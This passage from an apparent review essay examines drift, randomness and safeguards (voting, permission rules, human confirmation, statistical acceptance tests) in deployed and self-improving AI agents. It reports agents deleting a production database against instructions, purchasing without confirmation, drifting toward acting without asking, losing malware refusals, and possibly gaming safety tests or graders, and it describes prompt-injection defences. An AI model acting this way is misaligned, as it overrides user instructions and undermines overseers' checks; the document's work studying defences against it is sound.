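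Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures in the table. The June version's 51.1% is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The March version's 84.0% may overstate its ability, because many of the new numbers were easy. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would have scored almost as well.

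The critics also objected to the code test. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the output failed to run even when the code was correct. The critics concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability. Even so, the change would have broken the product of any company whose software runs the output directly. By contrast, the replacement model made the search agent far more successful without any change to the agent's own code. In March, the agent's software had often failed to parse GPT-4's replies.

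In the opinion test, Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, a check that most field studies lack. On the second run, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. From the March version to the June version, 27% of answers changed, about four times the larger rerun figure.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that studies of deployed models should always include such a check and state how small a change they could detect. He imagines a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, the study would find 4 misaligned answers from one and 9 from the other, but an unchanged model would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The study would need about 4,000 answers from each version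 to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Kaplan's experiments on two small models also show how monitoring could miss a real change. He trained one on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful, and its answers looked normal as long as it reasoned before answering. The effects of the harmful training appeared in its answers when he switched the reasoning off. A company that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could expose a change that its earlier tests had missed.

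*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found another reversal, this time in how a model responds to users who show signs of delusional thinking. In August 2025, the version of GPT-5 that developers use showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, under the same name, it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. Different people ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between them, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and the cause of the reversal is unknown.

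### Agents with lasting memory

Unlike Cursor and OpenAI, which pool many users' feedback in one model, a personal agent keeps notes for its owner. Such agents reached mainstream use in early 2026 with the release of open-source OpenClaw, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, communicates through messaging apps, and has separate files for its personality, instructions, long-term knowledge and background tasks. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that the agent updates these files as it learns and the software loads them in every session.

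Evidence from live OpenClaw agents consists mostly of single incidents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) recounts two from an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*. In the first, agents kept saving large email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. Each save was reasonable by itself, so rerunning the agent on one email from a clean state would not have revealed the problem. In the second, someone induced two agents to relay messages to each other, and they continued indefinitely because neither checked for a loop.

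*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that put 13 OpenClaw agents on a social network. The researchers denied the agents permission to edit their own personality files, because Shambaugh had documented drift of this kind earlier in the year. This made it easier to compare different personalities, but it meant the experiment could not show how often agents rewrite their own files.

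A test conversation in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) shows how the drift might happen. Over a series of routine office requests, an OpenClaw agent's memory file shifted towards acting first and asking for confirmation less often. When the user asked what it would carry into the next session, the agent listed this "execute-first" behaviour. But the user also told it to apply the behaviour to similar tasks, which an ordinary owner might never do.

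Many code repositories contain instruction files that coding agents read before they start work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) searched such files for references to paths that no longer existed, and studied three cases in depth. Each instruction had been correct until a documented change to the project, and each had survived later edits to its file. Real projects therefore do contain outdated guidance of the kind that misled Xu and colleagues' agents. The search was too small to show how common this is, and humans rather than agents may have written the outdated instructions.

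*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests agents with memories built from real repository histories. Memory helped them find and edit the right code, but it also made them fail tasks they could otherwise solve, mainly because they reused a memory without checking whether it still applied. Memories of unrelated work tended to cause more of these failures. Because the test replays past work, it cannot show how often programmers meet such failures or how quickly they correct them.

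### What builders report

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations and surveyed another 80. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. One got different scores from two runs with the same model, surrounding software and version, and could not tell whether a failure was due to chance or a design fault in the surrounding software. Repeated runs could show which, but this builder said testing every code change would cost too much.

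Builders also described agents getting better or worse when the provider updated the model, even though the agents' code and prompts stayed the same. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". A better model can also cause problems, because rules a team wrote to compensate for a weak model may hold back a stronger one.

In Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents, 38% of respondents named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Yet 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark and judged their agents by A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Without a fixed set of tasks to repeat, a team cannot estimate how much its agent's results vary between runs of the same task.

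Many teams keep the agent's runs short instead. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Teams cited the agent's unpredictable planning as one reason. In the refund example at temperature 0.5, the agent takes the most likely action at every step in a quarter of ten-step runs, and would do so in about half of five-step runs. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) describes similarly cautious teams that started with simple tasks and gradually gave their agents more autonomy.

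Both surveys record what builders said, so they are better evidence of what worries teams than of how much their agents' behaviour varies. Lyu and colleagues' sample is also skewed towards large technology companies, which employed 15 of the 20 interviewees.

### Incidents and missing comparisons

Some failures become public because of the harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues list three: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. A single incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would repeat the failure. To estimate that rate, the company would have to rerun the agent many times from its saved state and publish how often it failed.

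The larger studies and company accounts have more to compare, but few of them measure ordinary variation between reruns.

| Observation | What it compares | Reruns of the same version | Learning histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab | New model and its predecessor | Not reported | 1 |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Two versions in an A/B test | Not reported | 1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Two versions in an A/B test, then a rollback | Not reported | 1 |
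| Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 opinions | March and June versions | 2.8% and 7.0% of answers changed | None (OpenAI replaced the model) |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-5 | August and October results | Not reported | Unknown |

Companies also choose what to disclose. Cursor reports gains in products it sells, and it described the two faults in Composer's reward after fixing them. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It published a detailed explanation only after the update had gone wrong for a very large number of users, and it might never have publicly explained a smaller shift in behaviour.

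## Safeguards against chance errors

A rare error becomes likely in a long enough task. If an agent makes a serious mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} = 0.63$$

Operators can lower the risk of chance errors without changing the agent's memory, skills or weights. They can sample several answers and take a vote, restrict what the agent can write or do, or ask a human before the agent does anything irreversible. Some of these measures also limit the damage from a bad stored lesson, but voting can increase it.

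### Voting on each step

Suppose the software asks the model for three proposed actions at each step and carries out the one that at least two of them share. If each draw is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the wrong draws all propose the same action, the vote is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p = 0.001$ this is about 0.000003, so the risk over 1,000 steps falls from 63% to about 0.3%.

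If a bad stored lesson raises $p$ to 0.6, the same vote is wrong with probability 0.65, and a vote among five draws is wrong with probability 0.68. Voting selects the agent's most common answer, and the lesson has changed which answer that is. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) cites the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that a large enough majority of independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if each is right less than half the time.

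Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call made one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model wrote the next move and the position that resulted. The software kept drawing answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

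$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $p$ is now the chance that a single answer is right. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a single answer per step would almost certainly fail somewhere. A lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and it made every move correctly. At that error rate, the method needs only slightly more than three answers per step on average, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

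The errors were not fully independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the software discarded very long answers and badly formatted ones. With looser rules, the first two answers would both have been wrong on more steps than independence would predict. If even a tenth of the 0.001 error rate came from steps that the model always gets wrong, voting would leave about a 10% risk of at least one error over 1,000 steps, instead of 0.3%. Voting across different models may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer.

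The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because the strategy was known in advance, every step had one right answer, and software could compare the answers exactly. A refund agent's steps fit these conditions less neatly. The vote also has to come before the agent acts. Generating three proposals to refund a kettle takes three model calls and moves no money, while running the whole task three times could refund the customer three times.

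### Voting on whole runs

Voting adds much less when each vote is a complete agent run. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had agents with four different models search for the answers to 200 questions, ten times each. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which send the agent down a wrong path and tend to recur in other runs.

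Agreement was more useful as a filter. When agents answered only if all three runs agreed, three of the four models reached 87% to 88% accuracy, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. They answered 54% to 62% of the questions, at three times the cost. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point. The filter identifies cases to hand to a human but doesn't improve any answer.

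Comparing repeated draws is also weak against a learned error. When each draw has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, three draws disagree about three times in 1,000 steps, and they almost never agree on the wrong action. If learning raises that chance to 0.6, the three draws agree 28% of the time, and 77% of those unanimous answers are wrong.

A model can keep making the same error even if it has learned nothing during deployment. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of 198 hard science questions 64 times. Voting among these answers made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 points, because the gains on a minority of questions were large.

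### Forced output formats

A model can also fail by writing something that the software cannot use, such as the name of a tool that doesn't exist. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this. Before each draw, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break the required format and rescales the rest. In the refund example at temperature 1, removing `deny_request` from the format would raise the probability of `lookup_order` from 0.637 to 0.649 and of `escalate_case` from 0.202 to 0.206. The agent could no longer deny the request at this step, but it would be slightly more likely to escalate the case by mistake.

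In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking six open-weight models for a format such as JSON (a standard way to write structured data) lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by about 1.6 more. Three of the four closed models lost almost nothing when the format was requested but not enforced. Enforcement could still greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems with enforced XML, another data format. Letting a model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that enforcement does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, but the GPT-5.4 nano result suggests that real services don't always meet such conditions.

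Forcing output into a fixed format may harm an agent more than a model that only answers questions, because sometimes the right action is to do nothing. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen models a list of ten tools and forced them to name one or write "None". Compared with free writing, they chose the right tool more often when one was needed, but when none was, correct answers fell by as much as 29.5 points. In other cases the constraint produced 698 correct "None" answers that free writing had not, but 545 of these had been unreadable before, so it had mostly repaired the writing. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a forced format also suppresses tool calls. Lee attributes this to a format that forbids the bracket that opens a call.

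Meyerson and colleagues' software discarded malformed answers because they often came from confused reasoning. Forcing such an answer into a valid format would hide that warning sign. For a refund agent, this could be worse than an error message, because a mistaken refund call that would have failed for its bad format would instead pay out.

### Permission rules in ordinary code

A permission rule is a test that a tool call must pass before it runs. The shop might allow a refund only if the customer has filed a request, the order belongs to that customer, and the amount is no more than the price paid. The code takes these facts from the shop's records, so a stored note about generous refunds doesn't affect the test. If every call goes through the test and the agent can't edit the rules, a forbidden refund cannot happen, whether the agent would have attempted it in 0.1% of cases or 60%. The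 test doesn't stop bad actions that the rules permit, such as escalating every kettle complaint because the agent has learned to do so.

Rules written in the prompt are much weaker than rules enforced by a program. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tried to persuade three models to use forbidden tools. Even when the prompt listed the permitted tools, the models chose a forbidden one in 4% to 37% of cases. When a program removed the forbidden tools from the list of available tools before the model received it, the rate was zero.

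*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested coded rules without any attacker, which makes it a good test of protection against ordinary errors. Five Qwen models served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The researchers turned the companies' policies into 45 rules. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, when the rules were not enforced, and none when they were. When the software explained each denial, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when the software reported only that the call had not run, and agents then often repeated the same blocked call.

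In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) also measured repeatability. Their rules raised pass^5 from 20% to 32% on the airline tasks. That rise could be due to chance, but the rises in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 were statistically significant. A forbidden change to a booking usually ruins the task, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. With the rules, the agent made a third as many changes and completed more tasks. On the retail tasks, success stayed about the same.

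Most other trials concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) had a model write rules for each task and cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little reported loss of useful work. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with another model and found a much larger loss.

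| Trial | Harm measured | Harm, without and with rules | Tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, company policies | Forbidden changes | At least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only access | Successful direct attacks | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
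| Yu and colleagues, retail | Changes that broke the policy | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking | Successful attacks | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, rerun by Yu and colleagues, banking | Successful attacks | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

The loss of useful work depends mostly on how well the rules fit the tasks. The read-only agents could not change anything, so they failed nearly every task that required a change. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, a rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, so it blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. On some other AgentDojo tasks, their rules reduced useful work by up to 76 points. *AGENTCAP* (2026) reports that Progent's rules often block harmless values that the model hadn't predicted. Its own rules, which accept a value if trusted information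 supports it, reduced useful work by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

Having a model write the rules adds another source of chance errors, and these errors persist. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the written policies, took a vote over five samples, and checked the results mechanically. Without the vote and the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not have worked. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforced rules through the computer's operating system, stopped 78 of 106 unsafe tasks before the harm was complete, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent would have done safely.

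### Human confirmation

Changes that the customer had not approved made up 61% of the calls that the rules blocked in Yu and colleagues' airline test and 84% in the retail test. The prompt told the agent to ask for confirmation, but only the code enforced this. Such a check would also have stopped the agents in Liang and colleagues' experiments that skipped confirmation because of their own notes.

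An approval has to be specific to be of much use. In Sankar and colleagues' system, an approval covers one action with exact details, works once, and expires if the order record changes. But asking for approval of every change separately is tiresome, and policies can be vague about whether it is required. Yu and colleagues' figure of 66.3% is based on requiring a separate "yes" for each change. The figure is 36.8% if one "yes" covers a batch of announced changes.

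The person who confirms an action also needs a reason to object to mistakes. A customer may happily approve a refund she never requested, so the shop would need an employee to check it. If that employee catches nine in ten wrong refunds, an error rate of 0.001 falls to 0.0001 and a rate of 0.6 falls to 0.06, whereas voting would reduce only the first. Three draws that agree on a wrong refund also make the agent look confident, while an employee who keeps rejecting the same kind of refund will notice that something has changed.

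Human attention is limited, so it helps to save it for decisions that matter. In Shi and colleagues' system, rules can become stricter automatically, but any change that would permit more actions can require approval. Only 6% of changes were of that kind, and human review of these and of the initial rules reduced successful attacks from 1.0% to zero. Shi and colleagues warn that mistaken approvals would weaken the protection. The customers in Sankar's and Yu's trials were simulated, so those trials can't show how carefully real people read requests after seeing many in one day.

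### The dispute over determinism

Voting helps only if the sampled answers can differ. At temperature zero, a perfectly repeatable server would give the same answer every time, so extra votes would add no information. Meyerson and colleagues took one vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1.

Supporters of deterministic inference want to repeat a run exactly. An auditor could then see how an agent came to pay a refund, and an engineer could tell whether a software update had changed the output. Thinking Machines Lab, which developed the batch-invariant kernels, treats unexplained differences between runs as a fault to fix. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a tool from timing out, so repeating the model's text doesn't repeat the whole run.

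Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides most of that information. They report that tests with one deterministic answer miss rare dangerous outputs and make models look more robust to rewording than they are. These tests also miss some abilities that larger models show under repeated sampling, and methods that compare several lines of reasoning do much worse when output is deterministic.

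They propose two other kinds of stability. With a stable distribution, an agent that refunds the kettle in 15 of 20 runs this week does so about as often next week. With stable meaning, the customer gets the same refund even if the wording differs. A shop probably cares more about these than about identical text.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A server with repeatable arithmetic can still sample at temperature 1 and save the seed, so ten seeds can give ten different answers, and an auditor can replay any of them. Joshi and colleagues' strongest objections apply to relying on one answer per prompt, which repeatable arithmetic doesn't require. Some independent evidence backs their claim that deliberate sampling supports ability. DeepSWE-preview lost a third of its successes at temperature zero, but Devstral-2 lost none, so the benefit depends on the model.

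Determinism also has both advantages and drawbacks for security. Joshi and colleagues warn that once someone finds an exploit in a deterministic system, it will work every time. But an attacker could no longer get past a refusal just by repeating the request, as was possible with the models in Larsen's experiment.

### Whether less randomness starves learning

A learning agent has to try an action to learn its outcome. In the refund example, the agent starts with a clarifying question in 14.2% of cases at temperature 1 and 4.3% at temperature 0.5. Over 20 identical complaints, lowering the temperature reduces the chance that it does so at least once from 95% to 58%. With greedy decoding, it would never do so unless a differently worded complaint changed the scores. Voting has a similar effect, because the agent never sees the outcome of a proposal that lost.

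There seems to be no direct evidence that this slows learning in deployed agents. A good test would run many learning histories at each of two temperatures, freeze the resulting agents, and compare them all at the same temperature. The closest practical case is Cursor's Tab, whose training depends on random variation in its suggestions. Learning may also make majority voting less useful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a finding by Costello and colleagues that voting adds less as a model improves through self-training, possibly because learning reduces some of the variation that voting relies on.

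Fewer new attempts would also mean fewer harmful discoveries. In the earlier shortcut example, 88% of agents found the shortcut within 20 tasks. If a safeguard cut the chance of finding it from 0.1 per task to 0.01, only 18% would. Less randomness probably slows the discovery of both good and bad habits. A shop could avoid some of this trade-off by letting the agent sample freely in a simulated shop, where failed experiments do no harm, and using less random settings with real customers.

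## Safeguards on what an agent learns

An agent that experiments freely in a simulated shop will produce many possible lessons, and someone has to decide which ones it may use with real customers. Rejecting every lesson would prevent the agent from learning anything harmful, but also from improving. Evaluating a safeguard on learning therefore requires measuring both how much harm it prevents and how much of the improvement it retains.

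The usual safeguard is an acceptance test, which a change must pass before the agent keeps it. Many agents keep any change that raises their score on a small set of tasks, so they accept many changes that raised the score only by chance. Newer tests require stronger evidence that a change helps.

### A bet on the new version

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the usual rule with a bet. The old and new versions of the agent attempt the same tasks, one after another. The stake starts at 1, and the test multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does. Tasks where both succeed or both fail don't change the stake. The agent adopts the new version if the stake reaches 20 and keeps the old one if the tasks run out first.

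Eight straight wins are enough, because $1.5^8$ is 25.6, while seven wins give only 17.1. The new version needs 10 wins if it loses once and 13 if it loses three times.

Suppose the new version is no better than the old one, so each decisive task is at best a fair coin toss for it. The stake's average multiplier is then at most

$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$$

Over many imagined repeats of the test, the average stake therefore never rises above 1. If more than 5% of the repeats reached 20 and stopped there, they alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to that average, and the others couldn't lower it because a stake is never negative. So the chance of ever accepting a version that is no better is at most 5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the test runs, so testers can check the stake after every task and stop as soon as it reaches 20. If they did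 the same with an ordinary significance test, they would wrongly accept more than 5% of the versions that are no better.

ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small Qwen models that revised their own instructions, mostly for school mathematics. The models used 40 tasks to choose changes, and ZayxShawn used 120 separate tasks to check whether each change helped. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, so deleting it was a large improvement. The usual rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. The betting test accepted only the deletion. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 74 points under the betting test (standard deviation 4) and by 54 points under the usual rule (standard deviation 30).

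In another experiment, the models had no large improvement to find. The usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting test accepted at most one change for each model across three runs.

### When the agent tests many candidates

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. An agent that tests 30 useless candidates could accept up to 1.5 of them on average and, if the tests were independent, would have up to a 79% chance of accepting at least one. The actual risk is lower when the list of tasks is short, because a useless candidate then has few opportunities for a lucky streak.

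A stricter method shares the 5% among all the candidates. With 30 equal shares, each candidate gets 0.05/30, or 1/600, so its stake must reach 600, which takes 16 straight wins. An agent that runs indefinitely doesn't know how many candidates it will test. One schedule in Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Statistical Gödel Machines*, gives candidate number $k$ a share of

$$\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares never add up to more than 0.05. But the tenth candidate needs 19 straight wins, and the thirtieth needs 25.

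Reusing the same tasks causes a separate problem. Once an agent has seen its results on 40 tasks, it can write its next candidate to suit them, so the candidate's wins can no longer be treated as fair coin tosses. ZayxShawn's guarantee doesn't cover this case. Wu and colleagues therefore require fresh evidence collected after the agent has finished writing each candidate.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a looser goal. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad:

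$$E\left[\frac{\text{bad changes accepted}}{\max(\text{changes accepted},\, 1)}\right] \le q$$

Each accepted change allows the next test to be easier, because one bad change out of ten is a smaller share than one out of two. A language model also reads each proposal and assigns easier tests to promising ones. It does this before the test begins, so a poor judgement can waste part of the allowance but can't break the limit. TRUST also adjusts for reused tasks, but the guarantee holds only if that adjustment is large enough.

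Gao, Qi and Cui compared acceptance rules on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, using two models. They gave each agent 30 rounds to improve and repeated each combination five times. The table shows their results averaged over the six combinations of model and task set.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that did not help | Helpful proposals accepted | Final gain |
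|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| Betting test, 5% per candidate | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| 5% shared among all candidates | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

The shared limit prevented harm by accepting only three changes in 900 rounds. The version in the table used a cruder statistical test than the bet, so a better test might accept more. TRUST gained the most, but its 1.2-point lead over the usual rule could be chance. Its clearer advantage is that its agents almost never got worse while learning. Their largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points under the usual rule.

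TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao, Qi and Cui set $q$ to 30% and counted a change as bad only if it lowered the score by at least 10 points.

### Small gains need many tests

Strict tests also reject useful lessons, because small gains are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a new instruction raises the refund agent's success rate from 80% to 83% by fixing 9% of complaints and breaking 6%. Then 15% of complaints are decisive, and the new version wins 60% of those. In the betting test, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so a version has to win about 63% of decisive complaints for its stake to grow in the long run. Even with unlimited complaints, the test would accept this improvement less than half the time.

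Smaller bets work better when the improvement is small. If the test multiplies the stake by 1.2 for a win and 0.8 for a loss, the new instruction's stake will reach 20 after about 150 decisive complaints on average. Finding that many takes about 1,000 complaints in total, and both versions have to handle each one. A list of 40 complaints would contain only about six decisive ones, and even if the new instruction won all six, its stake would not reach 20 with the original bets.

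A looser test that accepts any higher score doesn't solve this. On 40 complaints, it would accept the new instruction about 61% of the time, but it would also accept an instruction that lowers success by 3 points about 24% of the time. Zeng and colleagues found that selection from single attempts is close to a coin toss, which reflects the same lack of information.

Rejecting many useful changes may reduce an agent's final gain less than expected. The betting test in Gao, Qi and Cui's comparison accepted only 8% of the helpful proposals but kept 95% of the usual rule's final gain. A few large improvements probably supplied most of the gain, and an agent can propose a rejected idea again later. The shortfall was larger when ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, so that deleting it added only about 18 points. The usual rule gained 18 points and the betting test 14.

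The objection is strongest for an agent that already works well and can improve only slightly. Its operator could reasonably use a loose test for notes about product names, where a mistake does little harm, and a strict one for notes about when to pay refunds.

### Counting what a change breaks

An agent's average score can rise even as it starts failing tasks it used to complete. A change that fixes 12 tasks and breaks 10 raises the score by two tasks, but customers who need those 10 tasks get worse service. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts fixed and broken tasks separately. Its test can give a broken task more weight than a fixed one, and it rejects any change that breaks too large a share of the tasks the agent could already do. It also rejects changes whose gains could easily be due to chance. A change that fixes eight tasks and breaks none passes this check, because eight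 coin tosses would all come up heads only 0.4% of the time. A change that fixes five and breaks three fails, because at least five of eight tosses would come up heads 36% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four models on five benchmarks. With the usual rule, after accepted changes, the agent failed between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it had previously solved, depending on the model and benchmark. With SAGE, the range was 0% to 5.1%. The final score was higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. The scores are reported without margins of error, and some of the failures on previously solved tasks may have been due to chance.

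SAGE still can't detect a fault in the grader. One of its benchmarks was the mathematics test with the giveaway answer, where a change that exploits the giveaway would fix many tasks and break few.

A test of task success also doesn't detect a loss of safety. SE-Agent's stored strategies made it better at fixing bugs but far less likely to refuse requests for malware, so they might well have passed an acceptance test that covered only bug fixes. The agent's operator would need a second, fixed set of tests for safety, with cases such as harmful requests and customers who push for refunds they aren't owed. It is better to catch the loss before the agent adopts the change, because the warning that Shao and colleagues added afterwards recovered only a small part of the lost safety.

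A fixed safety set would immediately reveal a drop as large as SE-Agent's, but smaller drops are harder to detect. Testers need about 760 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in refusals from 99% to 97%. They should also compare each new version with the original agent, not only with the previous version. If each update is allowed to be one point less safe than the last, ten updates can lose ten points without failing a test. TRUST's 10-point tolerance carries the same risk. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research by Feng and others (2021) on this gradual decline in medical prediction models, where statisticians call it bio-creep.

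The agent must not be able to read or edit the safety tests, or it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Wu and colleagues put the grader, the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no proposed change can alter. None of these trials of acceptance rules measured safety separately, so they don't show how much useful learning a safety requirement would reject.

### Checking skills before the agent uses them

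A bad skill can do more damage than a bad answer, because the agent may rely on it when writing later skills. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write skills from its attempts at 50 command-line tasks over five rounds. One version of the agent used each new skill immediately, while the other had to test it first.

| Round | Success, no check | Skills in use, no check | Success, with check | Skills in use, with check |
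|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

An agent with three hand-written skills solved 46%. The agent without the check lost most of its improvement after round 3, while the agent with the check kept improving.

A new skill first had to have the right format, cause no drop in success on 14 separate tasks, and pass a review by a language model. The software then added the skills that passed one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the whole group's results on those tasks. Removing either test on the separate tasks lowered the final success rate, to 62% without the test of each skill alone and to 64% without the group test. In the latter case, every skill had passed alone, so some skills probably conflicted with others.

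These results come from the same tasks that the agent learned from, and apparently from one learning history for each version. With only fourteen tasks, they are also noisy. Some of the benefit may come from having fewer skills. Testing a third version with 37 skills picked at random would have shown how much. On a separate set of 200 command-line tasks, the success rate was 69.0% with the checked skills, 65.5% with the unchecked skills and 57.5% with the hand-written ones. The gap between checked and unchecked skills is only seven tasks, which could be luck. The check seems to have prevented a real decline in this experiment, but its advantage on new tasks is uncertain.

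### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

No test will catch every wrong lesson, and some lessons are right only in certain situations. An agent is more likely to notice these problems if it can look up where a lesson came from. For example, the refund agent might look up the note "escalate refund requests for damaged kitchenware" and find that it is based on a single dispute, in which the customer had already received a refund.

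In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built and tested WikiTrace, a memory that links each lesson to a summary of the attempt behind it and to the full trajectory. The agent starts each task with all the lessons and with instructions to open the linked evidence if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, shop customer service and everyday apps. They measured overall success and how often the agent failed at tasks it could usually do without memory.

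| Agent | Average score | Failures on tasks it could usually do |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from rerunning the agent without memory, so it is due to chance. Any count of the tasks that a change breaks, including SAGE's, needs this comparison, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs looks like damage from learning.

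WikiTrace improved both numbers and cost 17% more per task than lessons alone. Part of the benefit may come from the instruction to check, because the agent did better than the one with only lessons even in runs where it never opened the evidence. In those runs, it also reported using fewer of the lessons. The tests measured failed tasks, not unsafe actions. Access to the evidence may not be enough to prevent unsafe actions, since Liang and colleagues' agents sometimes behaved just as unsafely with raw records as with summaries.

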